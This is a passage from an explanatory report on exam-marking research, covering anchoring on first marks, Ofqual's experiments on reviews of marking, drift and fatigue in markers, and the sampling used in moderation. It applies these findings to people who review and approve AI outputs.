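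The effect also appears in universities. In *Are Moderators Moderate?*, Garry, McCool and O'Neill ran an experiment with politics exams and found that moderators who saw the first grade stayed closer to it than independent second markers did. They concluded that double-blind marking is more objective and reliable. It is certainly more independent, but whether it is more reliable depends on why the moderators stayed closer to the first grade.

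### Bias or better evidence?

The obvious reading is that the first mark biases the second marker. Crisp and Johnson (2005), in *The use of annotations in examination marking*, cite the psychologist Donald Laming, who concluded from Murphy's results that the second examiner sees the first one's choice and takes it into account. *Examiners annotations practice and purpose* reports his explanation that when the mark scheme leaves an examiner uncertain, other information, such as a colleague's annotations, influences her judgement.

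But the second marker may have good reason to be influenced. A tick beside a barely legible line shows her that a colleague managed to read it. A comment in the margin may explain why an answer that looks wrong deserves credit. A blind marker can make mistakes that these annotations would have prevented. Billington also notes the view that taking a colleague's marks into account is a legitimate way for examiners to agree on a standard.

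We should expect a second marker who wants to give the best mark to move somewhat towards the first mark. If two markers are equally reliable and make independent errors, the best estimate is halfway between their marks, which implies a retained share of 0.5, as in Murphy's study. Vidal Rodeiro's figure of about a third is harder to justify this way, since it means that experienced examiners gave the original mark twice as much weight as their own judgement. They might still have been right to do so if the annotations showed them things they would have missed.

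The change in severity in the English experiment is some evidence against this more favourable reading. When the senior examiners marked blind, they marked the whole batch more generously, rather than just missing the occasional point. Annotations on individual answers seem unlikely to correct that unless the examiners used the original marks as a guide to the right standard. They may have done so, since the experiment began with only a brief meeting instead of the full training examiners get before a real exam.

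The retained share was about a third in both subjects, which also counts slightly against the idea that the annotations worked mainly by pointing out missed material. One might expect that kind of help to matter more in Greek, where examiners mostly gave marks for specified responses, than in English, where they judged the quality of the writing. This is weak evidence because there were only two sighted examiners per subject.

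The senior examiners' marks can also be compared with those of the assistants, who had worked blind. In English, the senior examiners' sighted marks correlated with the assistants' marks at 0.74, compared with 0.68 for their blind marks and 0.70 for the original marks. This improvement could simply come from combining two opinions, because a weighted average of the original mark (two thirds) and a senior examiner's blind mark (one third) would have a correlation of about 0.75 with the assistants' marks. The improvement therefore doesn't show that seeing the annotations helped the senior examiners understand the scripts better.

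Giving the best mark is also a different task from checking someone else's. A compromise between two opinions may well be the best single estimate, but it hides how far apart the opinions were. An organisation that wants to know whether the first judgement was badly wrong needs to know how much the checker disagreed with it before she compromised.

Annotations are also least helpful where the first marker overlooked something. Wilmut, who studied removing some or all marks and comments in a 1984 pilot for an exam board, pointed out that a second examiner is more likely to notice what the first has marked up and to miss what the first has missed. Annotations can therefore keep the second examiner from overlooking some things, while making the first marker's oversights harder to find. Much the same may be true of an AI summary that highlights some facts and leaves out others.

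None of these experiments can show whether seeing the first mark does more good than harm, because they mainly measure how closely the second mark agrees with the first. Suppose again that the first mark is 22 and the checker moves from 30 to 25 after seeing it. The retained share is the same whatever mark the essay deserves, but the move creates an error of 5 marks if the essay deserves 30 and cuts her error from 7 marks to 2 if it deserves 23.

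Ofqual said the research was less clear about which method gets closest to the true score. It also noted that most of the studies were about training and monitoring examiners or the general reliability of marking. A reviewer who knows that a school has challenged a mark may be more willing to overrule it.

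## Whether review with the first mark in view makes marks more accurate

In 2012 the Headmasters' and Headmistresses' Conference (HMC), an association of private school heads, published a report on flaws in marking and appeals, which Tes covered in *Private heads urge boards to shed 'rogue markers'*. Ofqual cites the HMC for the complaint that reviews rubber-stamp the original mark. The opposite complaint was that reviewers changed too many marks by one or two, and so swapped one reasonable mark for another. To judge either complaint, we need to know whether a review brings marks closer to what the work deserves. The anchoring experiments did not measure this, but a 2015 Ofqual experiment did.

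### Four ways to review a script

Ofqual took one exam paper, or unit, from each of three boards. Unit A had a mixture of question types, unit B had mostly short answers, and unit C had only medium and long ones. All 280 scripts had been through a real review in 2014, and all 32 examiners were senior examiners who had reviewed scripts for the same units that year. They reviewed or re-marked scripts in four ways:

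- **Sighted review:** The examiner saw the original marks and annotations, and was supposed to change a mark only if it could not be justified. This was the process in use at the time.
- **Sighted review with a tolerance:** The examiner did the same, but the researchers then threw out any new total within 2 marks of the original (or 3, in a second version).
- **One blind re-mark:** The examiner marked a clean copy, and the new mark replaced the original.
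- **Two blind re-marks with discussion:** Two examiners marked clean copies independently, then agreed by phone on a mark wherever they differed.

Ofqual estimated each script's true score by averaging all its blind marks. Of the original marks, 18% equalled the true score and 74% were within two marks of it. Two blind re-marks with discussion raised these figures to 28% and 86%. Sighted review came second, about 5 to 6 percentage points behind, so it achieved roughly half the improvement in marks within two of the true score.

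A single blind re-mark was less accurate than sighted review. Overall it was about as accurate as review with a tolerance, and in unit C, which had long answers, it was the least accurate of the four processes. Ofqual suggests that a lone blind marker is not influenced by the first mark but introduces small errors. All four processes still brought marks closer to the true score than the original marking had.

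The tolerance was meant to stop reviewers from swapping one reasonable mark for another. In unit A, a tolerance of 2 marks increased the share of unchanged totals from 20% to 74%, and a tolerance of 3 increased it to 87%. Discarding the small changes made marks less accurate on average, and the wider tolerance reduced accuracy more. That should not have happened if all the small changes had been swaps between reasonable marks, so some of them must have been real corrections.

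When Ofqual asked the examiners which process they would choose for the future, 14 of the 31 who replied picked the existing sighted review. Almost as many picked two blind re-marks with discussion, although the discussion alone took about six minutes per script. Nobody picked a single blind re-mark. One examiner liked seeing the original marks because they reassured her that she had not missed anything the first marker saw.

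### How far to trust the ranking

The main weakness of the experiment is that the true scores came from the same blind marks that Ofqual was testing. Judging by the numbers of scripts and examiners, each script had eight or twelve blind marks. If there were eight, each blind mark made up an eighth of the average that Ofqual compared it with. If the examiners' errors were independent and equally large, a single blind mark would be about 12% closer to that average than to the average mark from eight other examiners, and the average of two blind marks would be about 23% closer.

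A single blind re-mark did poorly despite this advantage, so its low ranking is probably right. It is less certain that two blind re-marks are better than sighted review, because their lead was only a few percentage points and much of it could come from the way Ofqual calculated the true scores.

The examiners also did the sighted reviews first, so they had already seen some of the scripts when they marked the clean copies. Ofqual thought they were unlikely to remember the marks among so many scripts.

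Schools had challenged all the scripts, and they tend to challenge marks that look wrong or fall just short of a grade. The original marks may therefore have contained more errors than usual. With scripts chosen at random, reviewers would have fewer errors to correct but just as many chances to introduce new ones. For AI sign-off, the results are therefore a better guide to checking outputs that someone has already questioned than to checking every output.

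### Why leaning on the first mark can help

How far a checker should move towards the first mark depends on how consistent each marker is. Suppose that both markers are right on average and that their errors are independent. If the final mark gives weight w to the first mark and 1 − w to the checker's own, its error has a variance of

w² × first marker's variance + (1 − w)² × checker's variance

This is smallest when

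weight on the first mark = checker's variance ÷ (first marker's variance + checker's variance)

The best share of her disagreement for the checker to keep is 1 minus this weight. If the first marker's scatter is 2 marks and the checker's is 3, their variances are 4 and 9. The first mark should then get a weight of 9 ÷ 13, or 0.69, and the checker should keep 31% of her disagreement.

The table shows the scatter of the final mark around the true score for three pairs of markers.

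| Process | Both markers: 3 marks | First marker 2, checker 3 | First marker 4, checker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the first mark alone | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Replace it with one blind mark | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Sighted review, retained share 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Sighted review, retained share one third | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Average two blind marks by checkers | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

When the markers are equally good, two blind marks are the most accurate, followed closely by sighted review and then by a single blind re-mark. The order was the same in Ofqual's experiment. A single blind re-mark does worst because it doesn't use the information in the first mark.

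The retained share of 0.7 is a rough estimate from the experiment itself. In unit A, the standard deviation of the mark changes was 2.66 marks in sighted review and 3.59 in blind re-marking, a ratio of 0.74. In unit C, the ratio was 0.67. In unit B it was almost exactly 1, but that figure depends heavily on what seems to be a single script whose mark rose by 44 or 45. These ratios are higher than the retained shares of a third to a half in the earlier experiments. Reviewers may be more independent when they know their job is to look for errors in a challenged mark. Standard deviations also give more weight to large disagreements, which reviewers may be more willing to act on.

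The formula implies that a reviewer signing off an AI's marks should sometimes change them very little. If the AI's scatter is 1 mark and the reviewer's is 3, she should move the AI's mark only a tenth of the way towards her own, and her review would reduce the scatter from 1 mark to 0.95. A manager reading the approval log would struggle to tell a reviewer who did this perfectly from one who was rubber-stamping.

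Giving more weight to a more accurate first marker improves marks on average, but it can leave rare large errors partly uncorrected. Suppose the first marker usually has a scatter of 2 marks, but overlooks a page in one script out of a hundred and gives it 12 marks too few. This raises her variance only from 4 to about 5.4, so the best fixed retained share for a checker with a scatter of 3 marks is still only 0.38, meaning that the checker moves the first mark 38% of the way towards her own. On the script with the missed page, she would typically add 4.5 marks and leave it 7.5 short.

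She would do better to keep a larger share of her disagreement when the disagreement is large. If her blind mark were 12 marks higher than the first mark, there would be about a 72% chance that the first marker had missed a page, and she should keep most or all of her disagreement. But she can do this only if she knows what mark she would have given without seeing the first one.

### What happens to challenged marks

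In summer 2025, 62.7% of reviewed GCSE component marks stayed the same, and the boards changed about 24% of challenged grades. According to *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*, 16.2% of the reviewed marks changed by one mark and 4.4% by five or more. About 70% of the changes were increases. These are the latest figures available, and Ofqual is due to publish the summer 2026 figures on 10 December 2026.

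Reviewers lowered some 45,800 component marks, yet only about 230 GCSE grades went down, probably mainly because schools request reviews for students just below a grade boundary. Under the points system used for A levels in 2014, a student with 179 points got a D and one with 180 got a C. An extra point would raise the first student's grade, but losing a few would not lower it. Some teachers told researchers working for Ofqual that a review in such cases was a "one way bet".

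Challenged scripts also tend to be close to a grade boundary, where a small change of mark can change the grade. Ofqual's *Making a mark…* (2014) reported that when a challenge raised a student's grade, the average difference was between one and two marks. That was within the tolerance exam boards allowed in the original marking, so many of these students may have received a second reasonable opinion rather than the correction of an error.

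The same selection makes it hard to draw conclusions about marks that nobody challenged. Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*, reports that reviews changed 37.3% of the GCSE marks they covered, and asks how many errors remain in unreviewed marks. The 37.3% can't simply be applied to those marks, because the marks that schools challenge are probably wrong more often. Some of the changes may also reflect differences of opinion rather than errors.

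The rate of change also varies widely between papers. Reviewers changed the mark in 76% of the 235 reviews of an AQA economics paper, but in only 17% of the 42,700 reviews of an AQA English language paper. Independent examiners disagree a great deal in English, so reviewers would probably have changed many more of the English marks if they had been free to substitute their own.

### Correcting errors only

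Since 2016, reviewers have been allowed to correct only marking errors. In 2014, the *Review of quality of marking in exams* had promised a new system for distinguishing these errors from legitimate variation in marks. Ofqual's *GCSE (9 to 1) Qualification Level Conditions and Requirements* also forbid examiners to review their own marking and require reviewers to record their reasons. Boards must train reviewers and monitor whether their decisions are consistent.

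Many heads disliked the change. In a radio debate transcribed in Ofqual's *HMC's numbers simply don't add up* (2016), HMC chairman Chris King said he had "very great fears" about it. The Tes comment piece *Exam regulator has failed pupils, parents and teachers* said Ofqual had ignored detailed counter-proposals from the HMC and the school leaders' union NAHT, which wanted trained examiners to re-mark papers from scratch. Ofqual replied in *Marking mistakes must be corrected, legitimate marks should stand* that a script can often have more than one fair mark.

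The two sides were partly arguing about different goals. By the weighting formula, a reviewer who would have given 25 to an essay marked 22 can usually make the mark more accurate by moving it part of the way towards 25. The rule forbids this if 22 was reasonable. Some accuracy is lost, but the rule is fairer to students who don't ask for a review.

Howard and Black (2017), in *Evaluation of Reviews of Marking and Moderation 2016*, examined how well reviewers followed the rule in its first year. Small mark changes had become less common in GCSE English but not in mathematics or biology, as one would expect if reviewers were making fewer changes based on opinion. For the same study, experienced reviewers and subject experts discussed 175 reviewed scripts in GCSE mathematics, AS biology and GCSE English literature, and tried to agree on the mark that a correct review would have given each one.

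| What the real reviewer did | Scripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly left the mark alone | 9 | 5% |
| Corrected it to the same mark as the panel | 40 | 23% |
| Changed it, but to a different mark from the panel's | 67 | 38% |
| Changed it although the panel found no error | 35 | 20% |
| Left an error uncorrected | 3 | 2% |
| Unclear, because the panel could not agree on a mark | 21 | 12% |

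The real review matched the panel's mark on 93% of individual answers but only 28% of scripts, because a script has many answers and one mistake is enough to make the total wrong. Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* says that examiners followed the rules in "a clear majority of cases", which is true of individual answers. Similarly, if someone signing off a long AI report handles 93% of its statements correctly, she will probably still let through or introduce a mistake.

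Readers cannot calculate a catch rate from the table. Howard and Black chose mostly scripts whose marks had changed, so the sample contains few errors that a reviewer could have missed altogether. The real review had left the total unchanged on only 15 of the scripts, and the panel found an uncorrected error in 3 of them. With so few scripts, the true proportion could plausibly be between 4% and 48%.

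The reviewers missed errors for different reasons. One mathematics student multiplied 0.75 by 0.8 in a grid, an unusual but valid method, and the working looked crossed out. Both the first marker and the reviewer gave no marks, but the panel gave one. In biology, a student described a sampling method as stratified but then proposed placing the sampling frame at random. The first marker gave the answer 4 marks. The reviewer noticed the contradiction and reduced the mark to 3, but missed that the description of how to use the tape measure was incomplete. The panel gave 2 marks because of both problems.

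Howard and Black also found signs of anchoring, with reviewers moving a mark in the right direction but not far enough. Most of them stopped 1 or 2 marks short of the panel's mark, but one should have taken off another 6 marks and another should have added 8 more.

### Reluctance to take marks away

Reviewers find it easier to raise a mark than to lower one. In the 2015 experiment, Ofqual could compare the sighted reviews with the real reviews of the same scripts from a year earlier. Both sets of reviewers had the same instructions, but the experimental reviews would not affect the students.

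| Unit | Raised in real review | Raised in experiment | Lowered in real review | Lowered in experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| B | 40% | 38% | 18% | 31% |
| C | 55% | 53% | 19% | 25% |

The examiners raised marks nearly as often in the experiment as in the real reviews, but lowered them much more often. They may have become a little stricter in the meantime, or been influenced by marking on paper instead of on screen. But if they had only become stricter, the share of marks they raised would probably have fallen further. Ofqual also suggests that reviewers hesitate to take marks from a real student. They don't know who the student is, but they can guess that the student was unhappy with the result.

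Howard and Black found the same tendency after the rule changed. On 16 scripts, the real reviewer and the panel moved the mark in opposite directions, and on 12 of them the reviewer added marks when she should have taken some away. In biology, the real reviewers raised more marks than they lowered, while the panel did the reverse.

In a survey of about 1,300 reviewers, 78% strongly disagreed that they tried to find a few extra marks for the candidate. Yet half said they would change a mark to give the candidate the benefit of the doubt where the first examiner had not, which the rule does not allow. Sympathy could affect human review of AI decisions in a similar way. If staff who check an AI's decisions on benefit claims are reluctant to take money from claimants, they will overturn wrong refusals more readily than wrong approvals.

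In the experiment, reviewers who could see the original marks changed the total on more than two thirds of the scripts and made marks more accurate overall, which does not support the complaint that reviews of marking are rubber-stamping. But the complaint may describe how some reviewers approach the task. When Ofqual asked the 31 examiners about their usual practice, 17 agreed that they were mainly looking to confirm the original marks, while others said they marked everything again. A student's chance of getting an error corrected may therefore depend on which reviewer gets the script.

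## How a checker's standard and attention change over time

A student's mark can depend on both who marks the script and when. Meadows and Billington describe a study at California State University in which readers marked the same two essays twice, a year apart, without knowing that the essays were repeats. On a six-point scale, they gave the same score only 20% of the time, and 17% of the scores differed by more than two points. Someone who approves AI outputs may be similarly inconsistent, over days rather than years.

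### Three kinds of change

Besides drifting in severity, a marker can become less consistent or start to avoid the ends of the scale (central tendency). The table shows how each change might affect the marks of three essays scored out of 40.

| Change in the marker | Essay worth 10 | Essay worth 20 | Essay worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Drift towards severity | 7 | 17 | 27 |
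| Growing inconsistency | 15 | 16 | 29 |
| Retreat to the middle | 15 | 20 | 25 |

An exam board could correct the drift by adding 3 marks to every essay, and could in principle stretch the compressed marks back out, but no adjustment would fix the inconsistent marks. A checker whose marks move toward the middle can also miss errors. Suppose the essay worth 30 was first given 22. If the checker now gives it 25, the difference is only 3 marks, and with a tolerance of 3 she accepts the 22.

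Markers' inconsistency seems to cause more scoring error than their severity, at least in some exams. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed five years of marks from a large essay exam. They estimated that 10% of essays would get a score at least 5 points out of 50 above or below what they deserved, mostly because markers were inconsistent rather than biased.

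The evidence is less clear on whether markers give marks closer to the middle of the range as they go on. *Research into marking quality* (2009), by QCA, the body then responsible for England's national tests, reports that training narrowed the range of marks people gave, although it was meant to widen it. This compares marks before and after training, so it doesn't show what happens over a long spell of marking. In a 1960 study of undergraduate scripts marked in alphabetical order, Farrell and Gilbert found slightly more extreme results in the second half of the alphabet. They had expected this because they thought markers grow either more confident or more tired.

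### A model of a marker who becomes stricter

If a marker's average falls from one week to the next, she may have become stricter or she may have received weaker essays. The many-facet Rasch model is a statistical model that separates the two, using essays that several markers have scored. For a test with a single question, Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives a version equivalent to

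ln(P<sub>k</sub> ÷ P<sub>k−1</sub>) = 1.7 × (θ<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>rt</sub> − d<sub>rk</sub>)

- P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that marker r gives student j's essay a score of k at time t, and P<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability of the next score down. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds between them.
- θ<sub>j</sub> is the student's ability. The average student has an ability of 0, and about two thirds of students are between −1 and 1.
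- β<sub>rt</sub> is the marker's severity at time t, which might be a particular day. The ordinary model has one severity per marker, β<sub>r</sub>, and so assumes that there is no drift.
- d<sub>rk</sub> is the extra difficulty of getting from a score of k − 1 to a score of k with this marker.
- 1.7 is a constant that sets the scale.

With more than one question, the model also subtracts the difficulty of the question.

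Uto tried the model on 134 student essays, which ten people marked from 1 to 5 over four days. He also asked another marker to become gradually stricter. The model's estimate of her severity rose each day, from −1.19 to −1.06, 0.08 and then 0.32.

Suppose she marks an essay by an average student. On the first day, the right-hand side of the equation, comparing a 4 with a 3, is 1.7 × (0 + 1.19 − 1.03), or about 0.27, so a 4 is about 1.3 times as likely as a 3. On the last day it is 1.7 × (0 − 0.32 − 1.03), or about −2.3, so a 3 is about ten times as likely as a 4. Repeating this for every step gives the probability of each score.

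| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | 1% | 33% | 43% | 23% | 3.9 |
| Fourth day | 2% | 29% | 63% | 6% | 0% | 2.7 |

One marker would give the same essay over a point less out of five if she reached it three days later, but she had been instructed to mark this way. Among the ten ordinary markers, the largest change between the first day and the last was 0.39, about a quarter of hers, and most hardly changed.

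The model requires more than one judgement of the same work, but in AI sign-off often only one person reviews each output. If her approval rate rises from 90% to 97%, you can't tell from the log whether the AI has improved or she has become more lenient.

### How much real markers drift

In a study published in 2000, Congdon and McQueen followed a team who spent seven days marking writing by 8,285 primary school pupils. At the end, the team re-marked the work from the first day. Meadows and Billington report that 10 of the 16 markers were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. According to Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, nine became stricter and one more lenient. (They give the total number of markers as ten, which seems to be the number who changed.)

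Drift was rarer in a 2009 study by Myford and Wolfe, which Baird and colleagues also describe. The 101 markers of an American English literature exam each scored 28 check essays. Only a small proportion drifted significantly, some towards severity and some towards leniency. When a marker's severity changed, it was usually on a single check rather than as part of a trend.

*Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) studied the marking of England's 2008 writing test for 14-year-olds. It found no overall drift in severity, but individual markers' severity varied a lot from one check to another. Markers also tended to give marks too close to the middle of the scale (central tendency). *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a report on the same year's test, found that most changes in average severity were not statistically significant. On the shorter writing task, experienced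 markers became on average a quarter of a mark more lenient by the fifth check, and new markers half a mark. Both groups had started out too strict, so this brought them closer to the correct marks. However, the markers knew that they were being checked and could lose the work if they did badly, so their everyday marking may have varied more.

Other studies have found little or no drift. Baird and colleagues analysed three years of AS geography and psychology marking and saw no sign that markers changed during any one exam series. In *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), the scoring company Measurement Incorporated reported that, over three years, drift in its own scoring changed students' results by less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

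These findings conflict less than they seem to. If half of a team becomes 2 marks stricter and the other half 2 marks more lenient, the average doesn't change, but two equally good essays can end up 4 marks apart. Small average drift therefore suggests that marking was steady across the whole exam, but it is weak evidence that any one marker was steady. If an organisation has only one reviewer for its AI's output, no one else's changes can offset that reviewer's.

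Unstable severity also makes it harder to correct a marker with a single adjustment. In a 2009 study of the clinical skills exam for American medical licences, Harik and colleagues found that adjustments based on a marker's earlier severity became much less useful over the following months, and in some cases eventually made scores worse. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers a national English exam from 2002 to 2014, concludes that a marker's behaviour is difficult to predict from one year to the next.

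Feedback does not reliably keep markers consistent. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) tracked the severity of essay markers in a Californian school exam over five successive periods. They gave team leaders information about the markers' drift to pass on, and planned to compare the results with a control condition. The comparison failed, which they attributed to contamination between the conditions at the team-leader level. The markers did drift towards the group's average, but some of that may be chance, because markers who look extreme in the first period have often had an unusual run of essays. In a study of A-level English, Pinot de Moira and colleagues found that feedback made no difference to most examiners' accuracy. A few who started out very strict or lenient became less accurate over time, and the researchers suggested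 that some of them had overcorrected.

### The work that came just before

A marker's judgement can also change from one script to the next. In 1975 Hales and Tokar had student teachers mark two average essays after either five good essays or five poor ones. The average essays got significantly lower marks after the good ones, which is known as a contrast effect. Hughes and colleagues later warned markers about the effect and asked them to sort the essays by quality before giving final marks, but it was about as large as among markers who had not been warned. Giving markers model essays for comparison did not remove it either. Spear found contrast effects even when practising teachers marked real science reports, which should leave less room for opinion than essays do.

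In live marking, the effect is sometimes the opposite. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analysed 146,727 scores that 88 trained markers gave to 67,500 English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. A computer distributed the essays at random, so good ones did not arrive in batches. For each score, the researchers counted how many of the marker's previous nine scores had been high. After a run of high scores, markers tended to give the next essay a higher score than its author's other results would suggest. This effect, called assimilation, was weaker among more experienced markers.

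Trained markers may keep each score close to the last few because they work partly out of habit. Alternatively, their standards may drift for short periods. If a marker is lenient for an hour, her scores in that hour will all be high, and each will seem to be influenced by the ones before. The study's design can't fully separate these explanations. In either case, someone approving AI outputs may judge a poor output too leniently after twenty good ones. A contrast effect would instead help the reviewer by making the poor output stand out. Most of the contrast experiments used inexperienced markers who made only a few judgements, so the Chinese data are probably the better guide to routine review.

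### Place in the queue and tiredness

Canvas, an online system that many universities use for handing in and grading coursework, shows graders the students' work in order of surname. Pei, Wang and Li, in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, used eight years of records from a large American university. Work graded between 50th and 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces, after allowing for students' past results and other characteristics. Comments on the later work were also more negative and less polite, even when the score was the same.

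When some graders worked backwards from Z to A, students near the start of the alphabet got the lower scores. This helps to show that a paper's position in the grading order causes at least part of the difference in scores. The penalty for any one student is small. The broadcaster KQED puts the gap between surnames in U to Z and those in A to E at 0.6 points out of 100.

Pei and colleagues argue that later work gets lower scores because grading quality falls, not because graders get better at finding mistakes. Their evidence is that students whose work was graded later were more likely to ask for a regrade. But the researchers took each piece's place in the queue from the last time its grade changed. If a grader changed a grade after a complaint, the piece would move towards the end of the queue, so complaints may have caused some of the late positions.

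Few studies vary how long markers work. In one from 2014, Ling, Mollaun and Xi had 72 markers score recorded answers from a test of spoken English, in shifts and sessions of different lengths. Markers with shorter shifts or sessions were on average faster, more accurate and more consistent. Those who worked six hours in three two-hour sessions were the most accurate. Overall accuracy was fairly high in all the groups, so long hours seem to make a competent marker only somewhat less accurate.

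People who only watch for problems may tire sooner. In Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments on radar operators' attention, people watched a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and pressed a key whenever it made an occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A checker who is rested and applies the right standard can still miss errors because they are rare. Exam research offers little evidence on this, since examiners who re-mark essays frequently find something to disagree with. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people search pictures.

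In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe (not the Wolfe who studied marking), Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures resembling luggage X-rays, and varied how many of the pictures contained a tool.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Fleck and Mitroff challenged this interpretation in 2007. They suspected that people who see hundreds of empty pictures get into a rhythm and press "nothing there" before they can stop themselves. When they let people correct their previous answer, the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare largely disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year with experiments using more realistic luggage pictures, in which the effect persisted despite several attempts to remove it. Hasty key presses probably explain many of the misses when the target is easy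 to recognise, but fewer when it is hard to see.

Wolfe's group concluded that when tools are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, so both the catch rate and the false alarm rate fall. They don't get worse at telling a tool from other objects. Demanding more evidence is partly sensible. Suppose an AI's letters contain some suspicious detail in 60% of wrong cases and 5% of right ones. If a tenth of the letters are wrong, 57% of those with a suspicious detail are wrong. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the figure is 11%. A reviewer who has followed up a dozen suspicious details and found one error will naturally start to ignore them.

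Studies of radiologists, who are experts and have good reason to take care, have given mixed results. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of chest images with an abnormality between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. Their measure reflects how well readers can tell normal from abnormal images, regardless of how much evidence they need to call an image abnormal, so it would not pick up the change that Wolfe's group describes. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) counted misses directly. They added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. They may also have been more alert because they knew it was a test, but the result is close to what we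 would expect from the luggage experiments.

### A day of approving AI outputs

Both problems can affect someone who reviews an AI's work all day. Her standard may move towards the AI's because she sees far more of its work than of anyone else's. Even in a single exercise, the senior English examiners in Vidal Rodeiro's experiment moved most of the way to the original markers' standard when they could see the original marks.

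Suppose an AI marks a certain kind of essay 4 marks too generously, and each week the checker's own standard closes a tenth of the remaining gap with the AI's. (This rate is illustrative; none of these studies measured drift towards an AI.) After three weeks, her blind mark would differ from the AI's by 2.9 marks, which is within a tolerance of 3, so she would stop objecting. Her manager would see fewer objections and might conclude that the AI had improved. A second reviewer might not reveal the problem, because someone who had spent the same three weeks with the same AI could have drifted the same way. Seed items would reveal it, because their definitive marks stay fixed.

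If the AI does improve, errors become rarer and she may catch a smaller share of them. At the miss rates from the luggage experiment, she would miss 16 errors if 1,000 outputs contained 100, and 3 if they contained only 10. The organisation would still be much better off with the improved AI, but her catch rate would drop from 84% to 70%. The number of errors that get through would therefore fall to about a fifth, while the number the AI makes would fall to a tenth. A catch rate measured during a trial of an early, error-prone version may therefore be too high for the version people use later.

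The luggage figures are not a reliable forecast for text. The rarity of errors should affect a reviewer much less if she keeps looking up the refund amount for every letter, because she isn't searching for something unusual. Rarity is more likely to matter when she reads a letter through to see whether anything seems wrong. If she reviewed 100 letters a day and one in a thousand contained an error, she would encounter one about every two working weeks, and she would probably never find out if she missed it.

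## What checking a sample can and cannot find

Having a person read every output is expensive, and reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Many organisations therefore check only a sample. Exam boards do the same with coursework and other projects that teachers mark. The current rules are in *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)* (2026), from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the boards.

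### How moderation works

Teachers mark all the work and write comments on it to explain their marks. They may not use AI as the sole or primary marker. Whatever an AI tool suggests, they must review each piece in full and decide the mark themselves. If several teachers mark the same component, the school must make sure they apply the same standard.

The school submits a mark for every student, and the board or its moderator chooses a sample from across the range of attainment. Each component has its own tolerance, which the exam board OCR describes as room for professional differences of opinion. At OxfordAQA (2025), a board for international schools, moderators start with part of the sample and look at more only if one of the school's marks is outside the tolerance.

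| What the moderator finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| The school's marks are within tolerance | The board accepts the school's marks for all its students |
| Marks are outside tolerance, but the moderator broadly agrees with the school's rank order | The board may adjust the marks of all the school's students |
| The moderator significantly disagrees with the rank order | The board may ask the school to reconsider its marks, or the moderator's marks may replace them for all students |

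Most boards calculate the adjustment by linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the pairs of marks. The table shows a simplified example with five projects and a tolerance of 3.

| School's mark | Moderator's mark | Difference | Adjusted mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | −1 | 10 |
| 20 | 19 | −1 | 18 |
| 30 | 27 | −3 | 26 |
| 40 | 33 | −7 | 34 |
| 50 | 42 | −8 | 42 |

The line here is

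adjusted mark = 2 + 0.8 × school's mark

The school has marked its best work too generously, and the adjustment corrects this for everyone. A student outside the sample who had 45 now gets 38. But the same adjustment can make an individual error worse. If a teacher overlooked a chapter in a project outside the sample and gave it 25 when it was worth 35, the adjustment lowers its mark to 22.

### What moderators do with the school's marks

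Moderators can see the original mark when they check a piece of work. Cuff (2017) interviewed ten moderators from four exam boards for *An exploratory investigation into how moderators of non-examined assessments make their judgements* and had them talk through their decisions. All ten knew the school's total mark before they judged a piece of work, and many assumed it was correct until they found evidence against it. One explained, "The teacher's right, unless I can find a reason why the teacher's wrong."

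The moderators tended to accept a mark quickly when they agreed with it and to look again when they didn't. One had given 13 to a piece that the school had given 8, then reread it and changed the mark to one within tolerance. Rereading can correct a moderator's mistakes, but if moderators reread only when they disagree, it will mostly move their marks closer to the school's. A principal moderator told Cuff that less experienced colleagues do change marks, but may take off four marks when they should take off ten. Another moderator admitted to being more inclined to agree with schools in June, when there is more work.

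Cuff warned that these habits could bias moderators towards confirming the school's marks. His study can't show how large the bias is, because nobody moderated the same work blind. The retained shares from the re-marking experiments suggest the bias could matter. If the moderator in the example had kept only a third of her disagreement, her two largest differences would have shrunk from 7 and 8 marks to 2.3 and 2.7. Both are within tolerance, so the board would have accepted all the school's marks. A larger sample would not have helped, since the school's marks would have influenced her on every extra script too.

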